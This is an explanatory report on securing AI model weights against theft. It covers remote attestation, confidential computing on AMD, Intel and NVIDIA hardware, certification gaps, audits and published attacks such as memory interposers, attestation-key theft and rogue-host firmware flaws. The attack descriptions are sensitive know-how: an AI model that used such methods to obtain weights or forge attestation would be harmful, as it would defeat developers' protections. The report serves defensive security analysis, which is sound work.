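Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring can miss some attacks. An attacker with enough control of the kernel can redirect its functions without changing the tables that the basic checks cover. Software for running AI models is often written in Python, and code that it loads while running may escape measurement. The monitoring also can't detect data hidden inside permitted connections, or an attacker who stays within the machine's normal pattern of behaviour. An employee who copies weights to an approved storage service might look like any other user.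 Physical attacks and undiscovered side channels are out of scope.

The framework treats the weights as data because hashing files of more than 100 gigabytes at start-up would take too long. It relies on authenticated encryption, which reveals during decryption whether anyone has altered the file but doesn't detect copying.

The program that checks the evidence runs inside the protected environment or right beside it, so gigabytes of sensitive memory contents don't have to leave the machine every minute. This placement also means an attacker who tampers with the program could make it sign false passes, so the draft recommends measuring its configuration too.

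To protect against insiders, the design has the platform vendor set the reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and the customer's administrators can't override them. This would stop an administrator from approving a modified kernel, but the customer would depend on the vendor to set those values honestly.

MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (2026) is at an early stage. MITRE released version 0.9.6 on 16 July 2026 with the University of Kansas and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The framework describes the review as a "learning phase" and asks for comments by 31 August. Both companies have a commercial interest in the approach, since Fr0ntierX develops a confidential computing platform and Invary makes software that checks running kernels.

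The draft lists an open-source reference implementation as future work, so outsiders can't yet use one to measure how often the checks catch an intruder or how much they slow a model down. The parts that matter most for AI are the least finished. The guidance on GPUs is optional, and there is no standard way to monitor a GPU while it runs. Each GPU has to produce its own report, so an eight-GPU server needs eight reports, and the draft doesn't establish how well this works at short intervals. It also doesn't yet define attestation for training runs spread across many machines.

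MITRE's annex *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes how companies could use attestation evidence to support claims under existing compliance standards, but explains that the mapping is not itself a certification. A vendor that advertises continuous attestation under this framework is therefore making its own claim, and a buyer should ask which layers the vendor has switched on and which gaps it has disclosed.

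## What does confidential computing promise, and who certifies it?

In the TPM example, the host decrypted the weights in its own memory, where anyone who controlled the host could read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights inside a TEE, where the host's operating system and administrators can't read them.

The main promise of confidential computing is that nobody outside can read the weights while the model runs. Laboratories have certified some of the hardware's cryptography, but for that main promise, buyers depend mostly on the chip makers' own signed statements and a few published security reviews.

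### From an encrypted file to a running model

A hypervisor is software that can run many simulated computers, called virtual machines (VMs), on one physical host. Ordinarily, it can read everything in a VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU itself.

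Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system that releases the key for the weights only after attestation. With a confidential VM and an NVIDIA GPU, it works roughly like this:

1. The cloud operator starts a confidential VM from an approved image, a file that contains the operating system and the program that will load the model. The processor measures the image.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and measures its own firmware. The VM and the GPU set up an encrypted connection.
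3. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for the data key.
4. The processor signs a report on the VM that includes the temporary public key. The GPU signs a separate report on itself.
5. The key service compares both reports with its approved values. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only this VM can decrypt it.
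6. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

The messages between the VM and the key service pass through the host's ordinary software, which can block them but can't read them.

The loading program must not contain secrets, because anyone who obtained the image could extract them. Since it contains none, the model's owner and the cloud provider can both inspect it. If the build is fully reproducible, each can also build the program from source code and check that the result is identical to the version in use.

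The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but it gives the provider a way to obtain the weights, which the confidential VM was meant to prevent. A developer that runs the service on its own machines avoids this problem, but has to build the service securely and get the attestation checks right.

The third option is to create and keep the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND as requiring this at SL4 and SL5. It can be awkward because some confidential VMs have no permanent protected storage, so a restart could erase the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

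### How the processor shuts out the host

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how AMD's version works. Circuits in the processor's memory controller encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, using a different key for each VM. When a VM pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the processor also encrypts the contents of the VM's registers, the small stores that hold the values the VM is working on.

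Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with a VM's memory. The hypervisor decides which physical memory each VM uses, so it could swap one encrypted page for another, or put back an old copy, without decrypting anything. AMD's processors therefore keep a table that records who owns each page and check it when software uses the memory, so tampering causes an error that the VM can detect.

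The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, creates the encryption keys and signs the attestation reports. Its signing key comes from values AMD fixed in the chip during manufacturing. A remote customer can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

Intel's design has a similar structure, combining memory encryption with the TDX Module, software that the processor measures before use. The module runs in a special processor mode, alongside the hypervisor and outside its control. According to Intel, attestation lets a customer confirm that the VM started from the expected image, that later measurements are as expected, and that the machine supports TDX and is fully up to date. This evidence depends on a certificate that Intel signs.

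### Extending the protection to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of including the accelerator. In the first, the accelerator has its own encryption, isolation and attestation. NVIDIA's H100 is their example.

The second approach attaches an accelerator without these features to a protected VM and relies on the processor or hypervisor to keep other software away from the accelerator. Data travels unencrypted between the VM and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design "is not airtight" and may be open to some side-channel attacks.

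A company that runs its models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips should ask the provider which approach applies and request evidence. The confidential mode on NVIDIA GPUs is not evidence of how either chip is protected.

Even NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the main processor for memory isolation and code verification, according to Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5. An attacker who defeats the Intel or AMD protection may therefore be able to undermine the GPU's protection as well. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever software the host runs. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the owner doesn't have to trust the main processor.

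Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might extract the weights by combining several operations that the system permits individually. Better isolation would not prevent this, and current accelerators have no mechanism that would. One possible remedy is to check fixed programs, both separately and in combination, and allow only those to run. Hardware changes take years, so the draft advises AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while new chips are still being designed.

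### What does the protection cost?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, another Confidential.ai paper, measured the slowdown by running each test twice on the same machine, once with confidential computing and once without. The machine had Intel processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
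| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Inference with unpatched software or an unfavourable workload | 30–40% |

The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed, but encrypted communication causes delays. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up because generating a single token can require well over a hundred instructions. In a synthetic test, sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times slower, while recording the whole sequence and sending it as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. Traffic between GPUs is also slower, and better software can't remove all of that slowdown.

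Cost is therefore a weak excuse for leaving the protection off during inference. Training is more expensive to protect. A slowdown of 10 to 13 percent could add more than $10 million to a training run with a $100 million computing bill.

The tests don't cover the largest models at full precision. Eight B200s have less than 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, too little for a model with two terabytes of weights. Such a model would need a second machine, and the tests did not measure encrypted traffic between machines, which, according to the paper, will probably be harder to handle efficiently. The paper also assumes the system is secure and measures only its speed.

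In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables detailed profiling and precise timing on the GPU because they could leak protected data. This makes performance problems harder to diagnose.

### Whom does the customer still have to trust?

Confidential computing reduces the number of parties that could read the weights, but not to zero. The table compares Asad and colleagues' account of AMD's threat model with NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a confidential VM together with a GPU.

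| Party or attack | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA's confidential VM and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, host software and cloud administrators | Not trusted with the VM's data | Not trusted with weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Chip maker and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted |
| Author of the approved image | Trusted | Trusted; a malicious image is out of scope |
| Administrator of the key service | Outside the chip's design | Trusted; a compromised administrator is out of scope |
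| Physical attack on a running machine | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Side channels | Out of scope, though AMD has reduced some of them | Out of scope |
| Switching the machine off | No protection | No protection |

Asad and colleagues think Intel's design, TDX, differs from AMD's mostly in names and firmware details. With TDX, the customer has to trust Intel, the TDX Module and the software inside the VM, but not the hypervisor.

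Because AMD's design does not cover physical attacks, customers must still partly trust their cloud provider. In most clouds, one company runs the hypervisor and owns the building. The design is meant to protect a VM from software attacks by that company, but it assumes that the company will not attach equipment to the memory of a running machine. Technicians can handle the hardware while it is switched off without breaking the design's assumptions. Researchers have shown that attacks on the memory of a running server are practical.

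According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE for RAND's SL4 or SL5 must include protection against physical attacks. An AI company can't meet that condition just by switching on a product whose maker excludes such attacks from its threat model. It needs extra protection around the hardware, and it has to trust the people who guard and maintain the servers.

Attestation identifies a software image but doesn't establish that the image is safe, so protecting the weights also depends on trusting the image's author. The AI developer usually writes or approves the image that handles its own weights, so a dishonest engineer with enough influence over that image could steal the weights without attacking the processor.

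NVIDIA's document also names a software provider that supplies the attestation program and the tools for building images. The customer trusts this provider to implement the protection correctly and fix flaws. NVIDIA says the parties can normally rely on signed software and measurements without reading all of one another's source code, but high-assurance systems may still need a source review or an outside audit.

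### Flaws in the product and mistakes in using it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks come from the confidential computing products themselves and include a flaw in the processor's isolation, GPU firmware that exposes protected memory, a supplier that ships sabotaged parts, and a stolen attestation key that lets a thief forge reports.

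A developer can do little about these beyond installing patches quickly and following published research. At SL5, RAND also recommends employing experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

Introduced risks come from the way the developer builds and runs its own system. Some are simple mistakes:

- The key service may accept requests from a VM in debug mode, which lets the operator inspect its memory.
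- The loading program may mishandle a malformed file, allowing an attacker to run code inside the protected VM.
- Someone may retire a flawed image but forget to withdraw its access to the key.
- An attacker may take over the computer that builds the image and add code that leaks the weights.

The developer can reduce these risks by reviewing the design and hiring people to attack the system. Product certificates cover almost only systemic risks. Even a perfect certificate for the processor and GPU would not show that the developer had approved a debug-mode VM, because that error is in the developer's own policy.

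### What have laboratories certified?

AMD has FIPS 140-3 certificates from NIST for cryptographic modules in two generations of its server processors. *Certificate #4941* covers the module in Genoa, and *Certificate #5085* covers the module in the newer Turin. Both certificates are Level 1 overall and mark non-invasive security, which includes side channels, as "N/A".

The modules are called "ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor", after the AMD Secure Processor, and NIST describes the Genoa module as providing cryptographic algorithms for the main chip. The certificate is therefore useful evidence about the component that creates keys and signs reports. But the memory controller encrypts a VM's memory, and the main processor cores check page ownership. A buyer can check the module's exact boundary in the security policy that AMD (2025) published for the Turin module. Unless the policy confirms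 that the boundary includes these parts, the certificate isn't evidence that SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out.

The accelerator that holds the weights can have a certificate of its own. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the H100's FIPS validation, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the chip had been validated at Level 2. But the certificate came late in the product's life. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), the H100 was still waiting for review on 10 July 2026, when customers could already use its successor, Blackwell.

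A FIPS validation of a GPU also covers less than a weight owner needs to know, because the laboratory doesn't try every way host software might read a model from the GPU's memory.

Intel's *Product Security Certification* lists validated modules for chipset security engines, a storage drive and other products, but none named TDX. The list isn't fully up to date, since it shows some modules as active after their expiry dates. Intel has also committed to making all products with cryptography that reach production from 2024 onwards "FIPS certifiable". This means designing and testing them so that Intel or a customer can obtain a validation later, not that they have already been validated.

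AWS's equivalent technology is Nitro, a set of chips and software that isolates customers' VMs from one another and from AWS's staff. The Nitro Card Security Engine reached the final stage of NIST's review in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. NIST's *IUT List* of 28 November, which covers modules in laboratory testing, includes two more Nitro modules. Their names refer to networking and storage encryption, so they appear to protect data on its way to or from a VM rather than the VM's memory.

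Nothing named TDX, SEV-SNP, Blackwell, TPU or Trainium appears on that list or on NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 23 November, which covers modules under government review. NIST does not display ten of the entries, and neither list includes modules that already have certificates. NVIDIA is still seeking validations. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the security controller in its Vera processor, a review began in September and continued into November.

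Common Criteria would be a better fit in principle, because evaluators could test a claim such as "the hypervisor cannot read the VM's memory" and try to break it. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a Common Criteria evaluation of NVIDIA's vehicle software at AVA_VAN.3, but that evaluation is not evidence about a data-centre GPU.

None of these certificates covers a confidential computing service as a whole, from the VM and the GPU to the key service and its access policy. The buyer has the vendors' own attestation for that combination. The company that designed the chip (AMD, Intel or NVIDIA) also wrote or approved its firmware and issued the certificate for the key that signs the attestation report. The signature can show that the report came from a genuine chip, but not that an independent examiner found the chip's isolation sound.

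### Reviews in place of certificates

Some vendors have let outsiders examine their designs. AWS promises in its service terms that its staff have no access to customers' data on Nitro. This is hard to check from outside, so the security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design and AWS's claims and published a report in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the report as third-party verification of the restriction on staff access.

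Intel and Google, which offers TDX machines to its cloud customers, have jointly examined Intel's TDX at least twice. In *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) considered attacks through malicious hardware, start-up firmware, hypervisors and VMs. They found vulnerabilities, including an unsafe performance-monitoring setting and a way to hijack interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and handle something else), and described how to fix them.

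The second review took five months in 2025. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, reviewers looked for flaws in version 1.5 of the TDX Module and concentrated on two features, one of which moves a running VM to another machine. New features had added code that the 2023 review did not cover, so its findings could not show whether version 1.5 was secure.

These reviews are in one respect better evidence than a FIPS certificate, because the reviewers looked for ways to break the isolation, which is the property a weight owner cares about. But the reviewers chose their own scope, and no public body checked their work or keeps a register of which versions they covered. A customer has to compare the reviewed version with the one it runs.

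Outsiders find NVIDIA's GPUs harder to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) notes that customers can switch on confidential mode without changing their AI software, but that the underlying system is complex and proprietary. Researchers lack the public detail they need to easily work out how the protection operates, let alone test it.

### Releasing weights to a customer's machines

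AI developers increasingly get requests to run their models on hardware that a customer controls, for example in a government's own cloud. The developer then has to protect the weights from the customer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal for doing this, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026.

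The developer signs a list of conditions that the customer's machine must meet. Much like the key service described above, a key broker then releases the decryption key after checking evidence from the processor and, where the conditions require it, from the GPU. It also checks whether the certificates behind that evidence have been revoked.

The developer can later withdraw access, but this only prevents new releases of the key.

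OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite also use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol's rules, but a developer has to test the hardware separately.

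The manifest is an open specification in developer preview, not a certification regime, so vendors declare their own compliance. It also depends on the security of the underlying chips. If an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's signature from a genuine one. OPAQUE refers to the published research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

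## What have attacks on confidential computing shown?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the main protections of confidential computing on current Intel and AMD server processors. Some of their attacks need physical access to a server and a device that costs between $50 and $1,000. Others need only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for the software flaws, but both companies leave protection against most physical attacks to whoever guards the machine.

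Four protections failed in one attack or another:

- confidentiality: outsiders can't read a VM's memory
- integrity: outsiders can't change that memory unnoticed
- freshness: the processor reads the latest data, not an old copy
- truthful attestation: a signed report describes the software that is really running

### Attacks through the memory modules

The four physical attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and a memory module. Passive interposers only record the encrypted data that passes through them, while active ones interfere with it.

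Several of the attacks target SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. SGX still matters for VMs because TDX attestation depends on a small SGX program that Intel signs.

| Attack | Access and cost | What failed | Products | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and control of the host; about $50 | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Out of scope; Intel suggested an optional integrity mode on newer chips |
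| WireTap (2025) | Physical access; up to $1,000 | Confidentiality and, through stolen keys, attestation | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the host; under $1,000 | Confidentiality and attestation | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's attestation indirectly | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit and control of the host; $159 in parts | Freshness and integrity; on TDX, also confidentiality and attestation | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel had already excluded physical replay attacks in 2025 |

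Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack using an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device could corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers used in the two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

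Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. The company therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. AMD also ruled out a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a bulletin that credits the Battering RAM researchers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the passive method to DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose official status was "UpToDate", so installing every available update would not have prevented the attack. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing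 keys from a program running inside a confidential VM.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The TEE.fail equipment was easier to notice because it had to slow the memory down. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact active device that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely through software. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

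The DDRop attack read the private memory of a victim's VM on TDX in its default mode and left no sign of tampering. It also made an attacker's VM pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's optional integrity mode would prevent the memory reads but not the false attestation. The false attestation may be enough for a weight owner to lose the model, because a key-release service would send the data key to the attacker's VM.

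### What the memory encryption leaves out

These attacks exploit weaknesses in how the processors use the AES cipher and don't require breaking the cipher itself. The encryption circuits in a vulnerable processor can therefore compute AES correctly and pass a known-answer test like those in FIPS 140.

One weakness is deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (scrambled data) until the encryption key changes. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer sees only two ciphertexts there and, after learning which is which, can read the location without the key. Values with many possibilities are harder to recognise, but programs often process secret keys in small pieces that have only a few possible values.

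The other weakness is the lack of freshness checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with undated, unnumbered pages. An attacker who blocks a new entry leaves the old one in place, and the owner later takes it for the current one. For example, a VM might change a permission from "allowed" to "denied" and still find "allowed" when it checks. The old data decrypts correctly, so the processor does not raise an error.

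Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that this resisted attacks like TEE.fail and Battering RAM, but that Intel dropped the product, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server version gave up such guarantees to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large AI model needs the larger amount of memory.

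Existing chips will keep these weaknesses. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with an update, and Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for new hardware.

### What a thief can do with one attestation key

Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than stealing the contents of a single VM. Anyone who has the key can sign a report describing any software, on any computer, and the signature will verify against the chip maker's certificate. The theft therefore affects every verifier that accepts the key, including those whose own servers haven't been tampered with.

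Suppose a thief has a copy of the encrypted weights and buys a server with a genuine Intel processor. At home, the thief extracts the server's attestation key and uses it to sign a false report that the server is running the developer's approved image. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine, fully updated Intel chip, and the thief can reach the service, it will release the data key to the thief. Guards at the developer's data centre can't prevent this because the thief never goes there.

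Requiring an attestation report from the GPU as well as the processor doesn't necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues passed the GPU check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from someone else's GPU, in a different computer, as their own. Meanwhile, they ran their GPU workloads without any TEE protection. SecurityWeek quotes the team explaining that NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential VM as its trust anchor, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

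The chip maker can revoke the certificate for a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Attestation results can also lag behind known problems. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2022 finding, SGX.Fail, that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

### Attacks from the host's software

Three attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026 required no interposer. An intruder who took over the host, or a cloud employee with enough control of it, could in principle carry them out remotely.

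| Attack | Access | What failed | AMD products | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Administrator control of the host | Confidentiality, integrity, attestation | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | Server fixes released in November and December 2025 |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Confidentiality, integrity, attestation | Shown on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Security firmware dated 12 August; platform firmware due in December |
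| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Confidentiality | EPYC server processors | Processor update dated 12 August; platform firmware due in November |

While the processor was still setting up its protections, Fabricked and Mior both interfered with the table that records who owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already described an attack on the same table that affected every AMD processor with SEV-SNP. Some ETH Zurich researchers worked on all three. Mior is a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix doesn't stop. Each time, AMD blocked a particular way of attacking the table, which gave customers little assurance that there were no others.

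Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the Fabricked attack gave a malicious host full read and write access to a VM's memory. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on the integrity of customers' systems and none on confidentiality. A weight owner who read only AMD's rating might not realise that the flaw could expose a model.

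The Mior test worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). It also produced attestation reports that described a harmless image while a malicious one was running. AMD's own security processor signed the false measurement, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key.

The researchers changed the machine's start-up firmware for the test, which someone with access only to the hypervisor couldn't have done. But AMD's threat model doesn't trust that firmware either, so *Mior* (2026) describes a failure of a protection AMD had promised. The need for an extra device is not much of an obstacle on AI servers, which contain many accelerator cards.

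Skyfall reads data that the processor leaves behind in its cache, a small, fast internal memory. *SKYFALL* also reports recovering parts of AMD's internal processor code. In one test, the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a confidential VM. They made this easier by changing the VM's kernel to pause at the right moment, but they expect a real attacker could reach the same point by other means.

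The data key for a model's weights is also tiny, so limits on how fast data can leave the building would not prevent such a leak.

There are other host-software attacks besides these three. SecurityWeek reported that StackWarp, another attack on SEV-SNP, could let a rogue employee at a cloud provider steal keys and passwords, though it considered real attacks unlikely. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory, and TDXRay (2026), which reconstructed users' prompts from VMs protected by Intel's TDX. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed together.

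Most of these flaws have fixes, unlike those in memory encryption. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked lists the minimum firmware version that a patched machine should show in its attestation report, so a key-release service can refuse machines running older firmware. But fixes are not always ready when a flaw becomes public. AMD released the Fabricked fixes for its main server chips about four months before publishing the bulletin, whereas the Mior findings became public in November while server makers were still waiting for AMD's platform firmware. In the weeks before it arrived, developers with vulnerable machines had to rely on other measures to keep attackers away from the host.

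### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A developer also needs to know that a connection ends at the machine that supplied the attestation. Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, so that the client can check that its connection ends inside an approved TEE.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection that relies on remote attestation to a different machine without the client noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems.

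Sakurai distinguishes diversion attacks from relay attacks. In a diversion attack, two machines run identical approved software, and the client connects to the wrong one. In a relay attack, the attacker reuses evidence from a genuine TEE in a separate connection and reads the traffic in between. SC Media treats the two as one problem, identified as CVE-2026-33697 and rated high severity, but the papers Sakurai cites use that identifier for the relay attack.

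The risk this poses to weights depends on the other machine and on how the service sends the key. Diversion to an identical VM in the same guarded building may do no harm, because that VM also runs the approved software, but diversion to a server in the attacker's own workshop could expose the data key to an interposer.

Sakurai argues that relay attacks fail against well-designed systems unless a private key leaks from the TEE. The key-release system described earlier follows a similar principle by encrypting the data key with a public key from the attestation report. But Sakurai assumes that private keys leak only through physical attacks, and the argument is more optimistic than SC Media's account of the seven tests. The internet standards group working on attested TLS is now adding formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check a protocol for such flaws.

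### Is it enough to guard the building?

Vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. Intel published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before Battering RAM. In its 2025 statement, Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platform's owner physically protects it. Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. Large cloud companies also have a strong commercial reason not to attack their customers.

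AMD sometimes fixes problems outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack, and the company released extra protection against it. Firmware updates can address some physical attacks, but they cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory.

The vendors' position is harder to reconcile with how the industry presents the technology. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. With an interposer, the company that runs the chip can undo that separation. Wombatech (2025) blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from large and small companies that use TEEs.

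Guards and locked doors protect much better against outsiders than against a technician who has a badge and a legitimate reason to open servers. DDRop needs only a short visit, and its parts cost less than the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest attacker class, although building and using it takes considerable skill. The researchers have published their designs, so later attackers could build on them.

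A technician acting alone may still fail, because the attack also requires control of the host's software, which the people who handle hardware in a well-run company may not have. The technician could get that control by working with a dishonest administrator or an outside hacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention people who tamper with servers during delivery, and authorities that compel a data centre to give them access.

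The data-centre owner is harder to defend against, because the owner usually controls the host's software as well as the building. The customer then has to rely on the owner's contract, reputation and honesty.

An AI developer with its own data centre has to worry about dishonest staff, since the company has no reason to steal its own weights. A developer's position is weakest when it sends weights to a customer's own site, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, because the customer controls the building.

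### Proving where a machine is

Attestation ordinarily identifies a machine's chip and software but not its location, so several proposals add evidence of who controls the machine. This would stop a thief using a server at home, even if the server's processor were genuine.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) combines a confidential VM's attestation with evidence from a TPM. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, and the verifier checks that both sets of measurements match and come from the same physical machine. The researchers built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud and proved mathematically that the design prevents certain relay attacks. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks comparable measurements of what a VM loads after launch.

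A separate group with a similar name, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations. According to Sakurai, adding a machine requires a majority vote and can involve a visit by members or tamper-evident radio tags.

TEE Anchor is simpler. Each processor has a unique identifier that its maker's certificates or attestation reports reveal. The organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence. The design covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors and doesn't need a TPM. Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own chips, though Sakurai says AMD's appears to be open only to cloud providers.

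In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about five milliseconds to a TDX check, while TPM evidence of the kind Proof of Cloud uses takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for protecting weights, because a server needs the data key only when it loads the model. TEE Anchor's more relevant benefit is that it avoids TPMs, so flaws such as TPM-FAIL can't undermine its evidence.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary attestation | Whom the developer must also trust |
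|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | Evidence that the VM runs on a known provider's machine | The provider, as guard and certificate issuer, and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A registered location for the processor | The members who inspect machines and vote on the register |
| TEE Anchor | Evidence that a named organisation manages the processor | That organisation and whoever controls its signing key |

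Cloud customers already depended on one of these parties, the data-centre owner, to prevent physical attacks, and the proposals let a verifier check who that owner is. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the provider as trusted, arguing that it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That argument is plausible for ordinary business data but less certain for a frontier model that a state wants, especially if the state can compel the provider to cooperate.

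TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest technician either. If a technician extracts the attestation key from an approved Intel server, reports forged with it will carry that server's approved identifier and could pass the check wherever they are produced. Proof of Cloud also requires matching TPM evidence, so the processor's key alone should not be enough to pass. With TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke its certificate for the server without waiting for Intel, but it first has to discover that someone has taken the key.

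## Do company-wide audits such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP cover weight theft?

Company-wide audits examine matters that product certificates don't, such as whether a company removes a departing engineer's access to its keys and whether it keeps its logs long enough to investigate a theft. But they cover weight theft only if the company includes the systems that hold the weights in the audit's scope. Even then, the company chooses many of the settings that determine how hard the theft would be.

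OpenAI and Anthropic advertise certificates for their commercial products. Neither company mentions its training clusters on the pages that list them.

### How the audits work

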